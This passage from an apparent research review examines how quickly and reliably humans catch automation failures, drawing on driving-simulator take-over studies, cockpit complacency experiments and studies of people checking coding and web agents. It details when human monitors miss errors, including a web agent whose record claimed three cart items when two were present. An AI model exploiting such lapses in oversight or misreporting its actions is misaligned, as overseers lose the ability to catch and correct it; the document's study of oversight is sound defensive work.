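For a failure with a budget of 4.7 seconds, the average margin is 0.33 + 1.69 = 2.02 seconds, and the average response time is 4.7 − 2.02 = 2.68 seconds. The same calculation for the four failures that each driver met repeatedly gives:

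| Time budget | Average response time | Average safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 9.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Drivers who always reacted after the same delay would have kept the whole of every extra second as margin. Drivers who always waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge would have kept none of it. These drivers kept about a third. (The line should not be stretched to very short budgets. At half a second it gives a response time of almost zero, which nobody can achieve.)

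In half of the trials, drivers also had to listen to a stream of letters and count certain ones. The counting task reduced the margin by only about 0.1 seconds and probably made responses a little more variable.

The same driver could be quick in one trial and slow in the next. Variation within drivers accounted for about 61 percent of the spread in the predicted margins, and differences between drivers for about 35 percent. Most of the variation would therefore remain even if only people with fast average responses were chosen. The split would probably differ in a wider population, since the 19 drivers were young people from one university and are likely to resemble one another more than drivers in general do.

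All drivers took control before the car reached the edge of the road, and the car ran off the road afterwards in only nine trials, or 0.25 percent. To estimate how often this would happen with people they had not tested, Mole and colleagues simulated many drivers from their fitted model. They counted the car as leaving the road if the driver took over with less than half a second to spare. With a budget of two seconds, which a driver might have if the car went straight ahead on a bend, 1.3 percent of simulated automation failures ended off the road without the counting task and 4.4 percent with it. For gradual failures, with budgets over four seconds, the figures were about 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent.

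Mole and colleagues regard these rates as a best case, because their drivers faced the road with few distractions and had met the failure dozens of times. They therefore added a one-second delay, the difference Zhang and colleagues had found between a first and a second take-over. More than 75 percent of failures then ended off the road in two examples, a bend on a rural road with a budget of 1.6 seconds and a motorway bend with 2.7 seconds. The increase is so steep because the fitted line gives an average margin of 1.3 seconds on the motorway bend, and the added delay leaves less than the half second a driver needs to steer back.

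The 75 percent figure is probably too high. The one-second difference comes from studies that mostly gave drivers warnings and longer time budgets, and drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent. On the rural bend the average response time is 0.7 seconds, so an extra second would more than double it. Still, the calculation shows that a short delay can use up the safety margin when the time budget is only slightly longer than the response time.

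### Evidence accumulation

In the silent failures, no signal told drivers how long they had, yet they still responded later to slower failures. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) sets out two rival accounts of how drivers decide to correct an error. Drivers might act as soon as the visible error passes a fixed threshold, or they might act once small discrepancies have added up over time to a large enough total, which is called evidence accumulation.

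The two accounts give different response times. Suppose the visible error grows steadily, so that after t seconds its size is kt. A driver with a threshold of c acts when kt = c:

t = c / k

The accumulated error after t seconds is kt²/2, so a driver who acts when the total reaches a responds at:

t = √(2a / k)

Let c = 2 and a = 2. When the error grows by one unit per second, both drivers respond after two seconds. When it grows a quarter as fast, the threshold driver responds after eight seconds and the accumulating driver after four, when the visible error is half as large as it was at the response to the faster failure. The drivers in the steering experiment behaved more like the accumulating driver, taking longer to respond to gradual failures but acting with a larger safety margin. Mole and colleagues suggest accumulation as an explanation but did not test it against the alternatives.

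Real evidence is noisy, and the standard models include this. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give the usual form as:

dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence accumulated so far, v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and σ dW is random noise. The person decides when D reaches the boundary a, and the models add a fixed time for seeing the signal and moving the hands or feet. A cautious person has a higher boundary.

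If evidence accumulates at a constant average rate v, with noise σ, until it reaches a single boundary a, the mean decision time is a / v and its standard deviation is σ√a / v^1.5. Halving v doubles the mean but multiplies the standard deviation by about 2.8. Weaker evidence therefore makes responses slower and much less predictable, which fits the correlation between the mean and spread of response times across the take-over studies.

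Accumulation models have moderate experimental support. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on how people brake, steer, overtake and cross roads. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over fixed delays or thresholds, but accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds, and most of the publications did not test their models on new data. The review left out take-overs from automation.

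*Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* describes a more controlled test. Participants watched an image of the back of a car and pressed a key as soon as the image began to grow, as it would if the car were braking. In one in six trials the image never grew, which let the researchers measure how often people pressed the key anyway. Recordings of brain activity alongside the key presses supported the accumulation account.

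In *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues tested drivers whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stopped working without warning. These drivers braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, and later still when the failure was less critical. Two versions of an accumulation model could reproduce these delays. In one, drivers who are only monitoring build up evidence more slowly. In the other, they ignore any closing of the gap that they expect the automation to handle.

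When automation fails silently, it is hard to tell whether drivers respond faster because evidence accumulates sooner or because they are more motivated, since a car that drifts faster is both easier to notice and more dangerous. Motivation probably matters more after a take-over request, because the beep is equally loud whether the driver has three seconds to respond or 15.

### Late warnings and wrong responses

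The drivers in Leeds had practised, and their job was to catch failures. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) studied how drivers respond when a system they have come to trust fails. They first drove cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot on a winding road and recorded how the systems failed. They then programmed the same behaviour into a simulator and tested 32 people aged 24 to 46.

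After almost nine kilometres without a fault, the simulated car came to a bend too tight for it to steer. One participant had been overriding the system and steered through the bend by hand. The other 31 crossed the centre line into the oncoming lane, with another car 2.75 seconds away. At that moment 29 of them had their hands off the wheel, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds. A warning appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the line. This was too late to help, because all the drivers reported realising that they had to act when the car was close to the line or crossing it. They spent an average of 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane.

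Paula and colleagues put the steering reaction time at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for someone already steering by hand. They reached this range by adding three parts:

- 0.25 to 0.49 seconds from crossing the line to the first hand movement;
- 0.34 to 0.54 seconds to get the hands back on the wheel and start steering;
- 0.59 to 0.71 seconds to turn the wheel as far as it would go in the manoeuvre.

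Each part is a confidence interval for an average, so the total does not cover the slowest drivers. Timing also started at the centre line, not when the car first began to run wide. The figures would have been longer if they had included that earlier period, when an attentive driver could already have noticed the error.

In a second scenario, the car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist, with a truck close behind. The car displayed a collision warning and sounded an alarm. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but only seven of the 32 did so before the car stopped. Another nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, seven pressed the brake, and nine did not move their foot. Half the drivers had read a sheet that explained how to override the system, but they did no better than the rest.

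Most of these drivers noticed immediately that something was happening. The required response was the opposite of what they had learned from years of driving, and the warning indicated that the braking was justified.

Drivers might do better with a continuous display of what the car has detected and the path it has planned than with a late warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers, each of whom met six silent failures. Drivers saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, the car's planned path, both, or neither. In a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the planned path might run straight through the hazard. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, while the planned path did more for their trust. The displays seem to have improved take-overs by improving awareness.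 This is an early result, because the study had four display conditions and two lighting conditions, with only about six drivers in each combination.

### How much time to give a driver

Seven seconds is a common time budget in take-over experiments. Researchers recommend budgets of five to 15 seconds, according to the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues. In the studies it compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, which left an average of six seconds of the recommended budget. The driver has only just touched the controls at that point and still needs some of the six seconds to brake or change lanes.

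Liang and colleagues also argue that a budget can be too long. Results improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, but then get worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or return to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues describe this pattern qualitatively and have not measured where the decline begins.

In an experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) gave 57 drivers a seven-second time budget for each of nine take-overs, and nobody crashed. Steering, braking and drivers' own ratings were best when five to six seconds remained after the take-over, which Liang and colleagues consider the best margin to provide.

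The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The budget was always seven seconds, so a margin of five to six seconds means the driver took over within about two seconds. The quickest responses may have come from the most capable drivers or in the easiest traffic, so giving slower drivers more time would not necessarily make them drive as well.

The drivers' stated preferences are more informative. On average they wanted more than seven seconds, and the slower they had been, the more they wanted:

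preferred budget = 0.86 × take-over time + 6.14

A driver who took two seconds to respond would want about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who took five would want about 10.4. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add 5.3 to 6.4 seconds. This rule's average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second warning. But nobody has yet driven with the rule in Liang and colleagues' experiments, and Mole and colleagues found that responses vary widely even within the same driver, which will make individual responses hard to predict.

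Response times on real roads may be quite different. The 2026 review cites 1,143 take-overs that four car manufacturers reported and calculates an average of 1.14 seconds for them, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The drivers and situations also differed, so the gap does not show that simulators make people slow, but it does make any single figure for human response time hard to defend, even within driving.

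### What carries over to AI agents

The strongest reason for caution in applying these findings to AI agents is that drivers get a different kind of evidence. A drifting car produces a continuous signal that grows in one direction, and drivers have years of practice at reading it. An AI agent's errors often produce no such signal. If an agent issues wrong refunds, for example, the fortieth looks the same as the first to an overseer watching the screen, and each looks like a correct one. In the accumulation model, evidence would then build up at a rate close to zero, and the overseer would reach the boundary only through noise, which amounts to a lucky guess, or after new evidence such as a complaint.

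Drivers also know what the danger is and can see roughly how close it is, which is probably why they responded faster to urgent failures and nearly always kept some margin. An overseer may not know that an account will be empty in ten minutes or that a deletion is permanent. We have no reason to expect her to hurry to meet a deadline she doesn't know about, so the line Mole and colleagues fitted is not a sound basis for predicting her response from her time budget.

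Responding is also simpler in a car. Drivers in these experiments rarely had to work out why the automation had failed, because steering back into the lane was right whatever the cause. With an AI agent, diagnosing the error can take longer than everything else, and the correct action may be unfamiliar. The closest parallel is the phantom braking experiment, in which most drivers failed to respond correctly even though the car had alerted them.

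Several patterns are not specific to driving and are likely to hold for people overseeing AI agents. People respond later when they are busy with something else, and they take longer to respond to a first failure than to a second. When average response times are longer, they also tend to be more spread out, and one person's times vary a great deal from one occasion to the next. An audible alert should also get a faster response than a message on a screen that nobody is looking at. The size of these effects for overseers of AI agents is unknown. Most of the driving experiments were also short, so they provide little evidence about how attention declines over a long watch.

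The driving times are most useful as a low estimate of how long people take to respond to an agent's error. The Leeds drivers were watching the road, expected failures and had one simple action to take, yet they took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond when the car was 4.7 seconds from the edge. An agent that changes ten files a second would change 27 files in that time.

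## How monitoring weakens as people come to rely on automation

The drivers in the Leeds steering experiment experienced a failure in every 15-second trial, so they had good reason to keep watching. An overseer whose AI agent has worked well for weeks has much less reason to watch and will probably look less often. Reliance means acting on an automated system's output or leaving it to run without checking. People adopt automation to rely on it, and reliance becomes complacency only when they check too little.

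Reliance on automation tends to go through a cycle. When the automation works well for a while, people check it less, so they notice the next failure late or not at all. If they discover the failure, they check closely again until another run of good work makes them less careful. If nobody discovers it, nothing prompts them to check more, and monitoring stays at its weakest. The evidence for this cycle comes almost entirely from simulated cockpits and cars.

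### Fewer looks and more missed failures

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) measured the early part of this cycle. In the study, 24 adults had three flight tasks on one screen. They did two by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and keeping fuel tanks at a set level. Software did the third task, watching four gauges and resetting any that went out of range.

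Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When the software missed one, no warning appeared and a green "OK" light misleadingly stayed on. The participant had ten seconds to notice the malfunction on the gauge and press a key.

The experiment consisted of four 30-minute sessions. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and nine for the rest. For the other half, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

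The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block people with unchanging software found fewer of its failures. After the fourth block, those with changing software were finding more than 80 percent, while the other group's rate stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they monitored everything by hand. Parasuraman and his team had predicted the difference between the groups, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it.

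Reaction times did not differ between the groups. Complacency appeared only in the share of errors still undetected at ten seconds, so average response times would not have shown it.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments of this kind with 40 people in total. In the second, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and those who missed them did so because other work competed for their attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises under this kind of multiple-task load. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

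Eye-tracking supports the attention account. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people look at the underlying readings less often when a task is automated than when they do it by hand. The review also describes an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather after its crew, occupied with a cockpit light, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

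People do not always use the attention that automation frees for other work. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and reported their thoughts when asked. When the pilots had more automation and nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

Participants in the 1992 experiment faced two or seven failures every ten minutes, far more than a good AI agent would produce. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) describes a test with one failure in a 30-minute session. Monitoring weakened within that half hour among people who also had other flight tasks, and fewer of them found the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. People who had only the flight display to monitor did equally well in both periods.

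Not every experiment has found this effect. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people with a computer aid detected the problems it missed about as well as people without one. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of partly automated cars have also reached different conclusions about whether drivers look away from the road more when the automation is on. The size of the effect probably depends on how much other work people have and how interesting that work is.

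### How much the automation does

Automation ranges from filtering information to choosing an action and carrying it out. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared lower and higher degrees of automation using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. With more automation, people and machines together performed better while everything worked (0.51), but people performed worse when the automation failed and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34). They also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29).

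Both effects on performance were stronger in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action, with correlations of 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns. AI agents go well beyond analysing information, since they choose most of their own steps.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because only two of the six experiments in that comparison seem to have tested a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning do not dispute how the meta-analysts chose their 18 experiments, but they doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance with a reasonably complex system. The breakdowns were also complete, so these results concern how well people take over a task rather than how well they notice errors by an agent that is still running. The results give reason to expect that an overseer who has left all the decisions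 to the agent will diagnose and repair errors slowly, but they provide no estimate of how slowly.

### The vigilance decrement and automation bias

The billing overseer might miss a wrong refund for different reasons. She may have been answering email because the agent is nearly always right, which is complacency if the stakes warranted checking the ledger. She may have been staring at the ledger for an hour and no longer taking it in. This decline in detection over a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. Or she may have accepted the refund without examining it because a fraud filter marked it as safe, which is automation bias. A rest break might help an overseer who is worn out from watching, but it wouldn't help one who is busy with her email.

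Research on the vigilance decrement began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more signals from enemy submarines after about half an hour on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline in the laboratory by having people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention comes from this research.

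The same decline appears in automated cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

A follow-up tested 60 drivers on such a watch for 40 minutes. Every two or four seconds the car passed another vehicle waiting at a junction, visible for about a third of a second. Drivers had to press a button if the vehicle stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, which about one in 19 did. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes, according to the engineering news site Electronics360. Most of the decline in detection came between the first and second ten minutes.

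Drivers did worse when vehicles came more often or appeared on an unpredictable side of the road. This suggests that monitoring exhausted them rather than bored them, since a busier road should have relieved boredom. Giving a tired overseer more to monitor could therefore worsen their performance. False alarms also fell during the drive, so drivers may have missed some hazards because they grew more reluctant to press the button. In a 45-minute experiment with 117 people, both the ability to tell hazards from harmless vehicles and the willingness to respond changed over time.

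These drivers' detection declined even though they had no other task, while people who had only the cockpit gauges to watch did well. This is probably because the evidence lasted longer in the cockpit. A faulty gauge stayed out of range for up to ten seconds, so a participant could look away and still catch it. An AI agent's log stays on the screen, so someone monitoring it can also look away and still catch an error. A live view of an agent clicking through web pages is more like the road, because each page soon replaces the last.

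Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the 2010 review. People fail to act because an automated aid did not alert them (omission), or they follow its advice when the advice is wrong (commission). Both individuals and teams make these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevent them. The review treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping because attention is central to both.

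Companies that use software to monitor their AI agents should expect human reviewers to make errors of omission in particular. If the monitor in the OpenAI incident had flagged nothing, a reviewer who had come to depend on it might not have looked at all.

### What people do after a failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 drivers during and after failures of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove along 33 kilometres of motorway in about 15 minutes. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. In one of their three drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the rest. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at eight points in each drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

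Drivers' trust fell immediately, by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the early-failure group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more when the failure began, but by the end of the drive they were watching it no more than at the start.

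The extra watching disappeared as quickly as it had come, although Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to fade slowly, as the loss of trust did. They measured it in one-minute periods for 19 drivers, so they could have missed a slower decline. Still, extra attention that fades within a 15-minute drive offers little protection against a system that fails once a month. People who work with coding agents also look more closely after a visible failure.

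Renewed attention may also be incomplete while it lasts. Parasuraman and colleagues switched off the gauge software for the last 20 minutes of their 1992 experiment. People who had worked with unchanging software then found more of the malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the group whose software had varied.

People may also become less willing to use a system after seeing it fail. Earlier research on simple algorithms found that people often abandon them after even minor mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to errors by a generative AI tool that draws diagrams. The tool made one diagram at a time from a written request, so it was not an AI agent.

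Each of 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

A participant who cared only about her average winnings, and expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, should have bid 50 cents times the tool's success rate.

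| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid that matches the success rate | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell by 22 percent as errors became five times as common, half the 44 percent drop in the calculated bids, so people responded less than the difference in success would justify. Some of their caution about the most reliable version may have come from doubt that they could write a good request. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only a cent or two more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more.

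These bids measure how willing people are to use a tool, not how closely they would check its work. Before bidding, participants also saw a summary of the tool's errors, which an overseer rarely gets.

### When checking less is sensible

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, acknowledge that shifting attention from the automation to manual work may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. They also discuss the danger of circular reasoning, in which a missed error is the only evidence of the complacency used to explain it. Even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some errors, so judging a person complacent requires a standard for how much they should have checked.

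Whether it is complacent to leave an agent's actions unchecked depends on what an error costs. Suppose that checking a refund takes $1 of the overseer's time and always reveals whether it is wrong, and that each wrong refund loses the company $50. Checking every refund saves money only if more than one in 50 is wrong. With one error in 1,000, the overseer would spend $1,000 on checks to save $50, so leaving most refunds unchecked is not complacent. But if the agent also deletes customer accounts at the same error rate, and each wrong deletion loses the company $50,000, each $1 check of a deletion saves an average of $50.

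The 1992 experiment offers some support for the view that the participants behaved reasonably. Parasuraman and colleagues told them to focus on the two manual tasks because the gauges were automated, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. A missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds and did no harm.

Three other results fit less well with the idea that people were adjusting their checks sensibly. First, if the groups were equal in size, both faced the same number of failures on average, yet the group whose software varied in reliability found far more of them. Changing reliability is a reason to check more, which may explain part of the gap. Second, the group that missed more failures did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the attention it saved brought no measurable gain. Third, among people whose software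 had constant reliability, those who faced seven failures per block did not detect a significantly different share from those who faced two, although frequent failures should justify closer watching. Those subgroups had only about six people each, so the study could have missed a real difference.

The experiment shows that steady automation makes people miss more failures, but it does not prove that they checked too little. To prove that, researchers would have to assign a penalty to each missed failure and each look at the gauges.

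A sensible policy also requires knowing the error rate, which is harder to estimate when checks are rare. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of its refunds wrong without any warning. An overseer who checks all of the first 1,000 refunds will find about 20 errors, while one who checks a random 100 of them will find about two. If the second overseer counts these as two errors in 1,000 refunds, she will think the error rate is a tenth of what it is, and may check even less.

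Counting only the refunds she checked removes this bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. After 50 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A good record also stops being informative when the agent's software changes or the agent starts on a different kind of task. The argument for checking less is therefore strongest when the agent does one stable job, its errors do little harm, and its record comes from regular random checks.

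### What helps people keep checking

The best-supported remedy in these experiments is to give people back some of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested moving a task between the automation and the person, based on either a model of when the person would need the change or how well the person was performing. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation.

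Another part of the 1992 report found little sign that handing work back to people disrupts their performance. Twenty-four people did the same three flight tasks. Most of them alternated between ten-minute periods with one task automated and periods in which they did everything by hand, and they did not perform significantly worse after returning to manual control. The billing overseer could similarly process a batch of refunds herself from time to time. This would also keep her in practice in case the agent fails, but the benefit for monitoring is untested in this kind of work.

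People also stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied, but nobody would make an agent less reliable on purpose just for that. Planting occasional harmless errors might have a similar effect, as long as someone removes any that the overseer doesn't.

Making the automation easier to see has been less successful. Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, and neither worked. This makes sense if people miss failures because their attention is on another task, since someone concentrating on the fuel tanks could still miss a gauge in the middle of the screen.

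Higher stakes may lead people to monitor automation more closely. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers looked at the video for 42 percent of a low-risk drive and 27 percent of a high-risk one. They also took manual control more often in the high-risk drive, 3.3 times compared with 1.3. That drive combined heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves by the car and a threat to withhold half the driver's payment. Drivers could see most of these dangers through the windscreen, and the experiment cannot show whether the money alone would have made them look up. An overseer who only hears that an agent's errors are expensive may not respond as strongly.

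## How people find errors in an AI agent's work

Checking an agent's work more often helps only if the overseer can recognise its errors. Most experiments with AI agents have studied this ability. They record whether people find an error, but rarely how long after it occurs.

### A coding agent with planted defects

The most detailed evidence comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose 36 participants all knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short tasks. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, a piece of code that does a single job, and the agent wrote it directly into their file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. To finish, they had to get the code to pass automatic checks. They were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

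The experimenters planted the defects so that each participant got two correct functions, two that failed the checks and two with a silent defect. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had actually turned out.

People fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks analysed (39 percent). The analysis excludes one participant's last silent-defect task, on which they did nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with their checking in each task.

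| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent-defect task | 71 | |
| At least one check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 | 92% |
| A check aimed at something the task required | 40 | 62% |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 86% |
| Defect fixed | 26 | 87% |

People fixed two more defects without going through these stages, at least one of them by reading the code. These two bring the total to 28.

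Most of the failures happened when people chose what to check. For two thirds of the 43 defects that nobody fixed, the person never tested a specific requirement. Six of those defects got no extra check, and the other 23 got only generic ones, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five more tasks, people tested a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the problem but failed to repair it.

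When people handed in their work, 55 percent of the errors (39 of 71) were therefore still undetected. Deciding whether a check is generic or relevant takes some judgement. A second researcher separately coded about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first 75 percent of the time, so the exact counts could shift a little.

### Why a generic check misses an omitted refund

One of the tasks was to write a function that works out each member's balance from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The correct rule is:

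balance = approved charges − refunds

The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and skipped it, so the faulty rule was:

balance = approved charges

The results of the two rules differ by the amount refunded. Any test without a refund therefore gives the right answer, and running more such tests won't reveal the error. Some invented amounts show which tests can.

| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty code |
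|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge, and a $25 charge that was cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and $15 refund | $25 | $40 |
| $40 charge and $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The second test is reasonable because the task mentions cancellations, but it cannot expose this defect. The third can, provided the person works out that the answer should be $25. Someone who enters the numbers and sees a plausible $40 may well accept it. The fourth test, which Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, is easier to interpret because a customer who got everything back obviously owes nothing.

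When a person asks an agent to check its own code, the agent chooses the tests. If it has misunderstood what a refund is, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Asking about a specific risk ("what happens when a charge is refunded in full?") is more likely to help, but the person must already have thought of that risk.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and nine of the 12 people who encountered it fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a function that was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room but also merged back-to-back classes. A class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became a single booking from nine to eleven, which is easy to accept as correct. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the experimenters planted and is not a good general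 estimate of how many errors people catch.

### Confidence and time on task

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which the silent defect remained. In the first round, the average rating was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not make their second-round ratings noticeably more accurate. So an overseer's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second review.

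Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task with the defect they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, since people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

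Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The first figure is longer than the detection latency because it covers the whole task. It includes the time participants spent reading the instructions and asking for the code, before the agent had made any error, and the time they spent repairing and retesting the code after they recognised the defect.

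The 5.8-minute figure is even further from a detection latency, because it measures the time until the person handed in code that was still wrong. If a researcher treated both figures as detection latencies, the errors people never found would appear to be the ones they noticed fastest.

A proper measure of the latency would run from when the agent writes the faulty line to the first sign that the person has noticed the error, such as a question about refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues logged prompts, edits and test runs, so they may well have the data for this, but they report times only for whole tasks.

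The five-minute difference also doesn't prove that longer checking finds more defects, because people must have spent some of that time on repairs. Of the six tasks, the refund task had the shortest average duration (6.1 minutes) and the highest success rate. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-time task, and almost all of them missed the defect. More time probably helps only people who use it to check the requirement that the defect violates.

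Visible activity is not a good sign of careful oversight either. Participants spent 62 percent of the task not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time. A company that judged its overseers' attention by their keystrokes could mistake the careful ones for idle.

### After a visible failure

People found silent defects about two times in five, whether the defects came before or after the task with the visible failure. The order of the tasks may still have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between.

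Similarly, drivers in the simulated self-driving car watched the road after it swerved but soon stopped again. If the effect is real, a single good result is enough to undo the effect of the warning. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and different tasks appeared in the two positions, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

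The difference between the two rounds was larger. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They made extra checks in about nine tasks out of ten in both rounds, but in the second they chose better checks and understood the results better, so the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent.

Participants may have improved because they had just learned which of their earlier solutions were wrong. One participant had been sure of all three, learned that one had failed, and then checked more carefully in case there was a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone received the feedback and so there was no comparison group. Even so, telling overseers about errors they have missed takes little effort, and it is worth testing with a comparison group.

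### Displays of the agent's actions

If people often fail to check the right thing, a better display might help them find it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this idea with Magentic-UI, the web agent they had already watched twelve people use. The agent's ordinary record contains its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

The first study had shown that this was not enough. People working with the agent got the cost of the aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, according to the record, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

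In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary, all made by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions, in order;
- a short written answer whose underlined phrases opened the supporting screenshots, called "Citation";
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the agent's assumptions, called "Specification".

Participants could also open the full record.

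| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the checklist but also took longest. The comparison is rough because each summary had its own three questions, and one set may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers are each based on 23 verdicts, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. People also talked through their reasoning as they worked, which added to their times.

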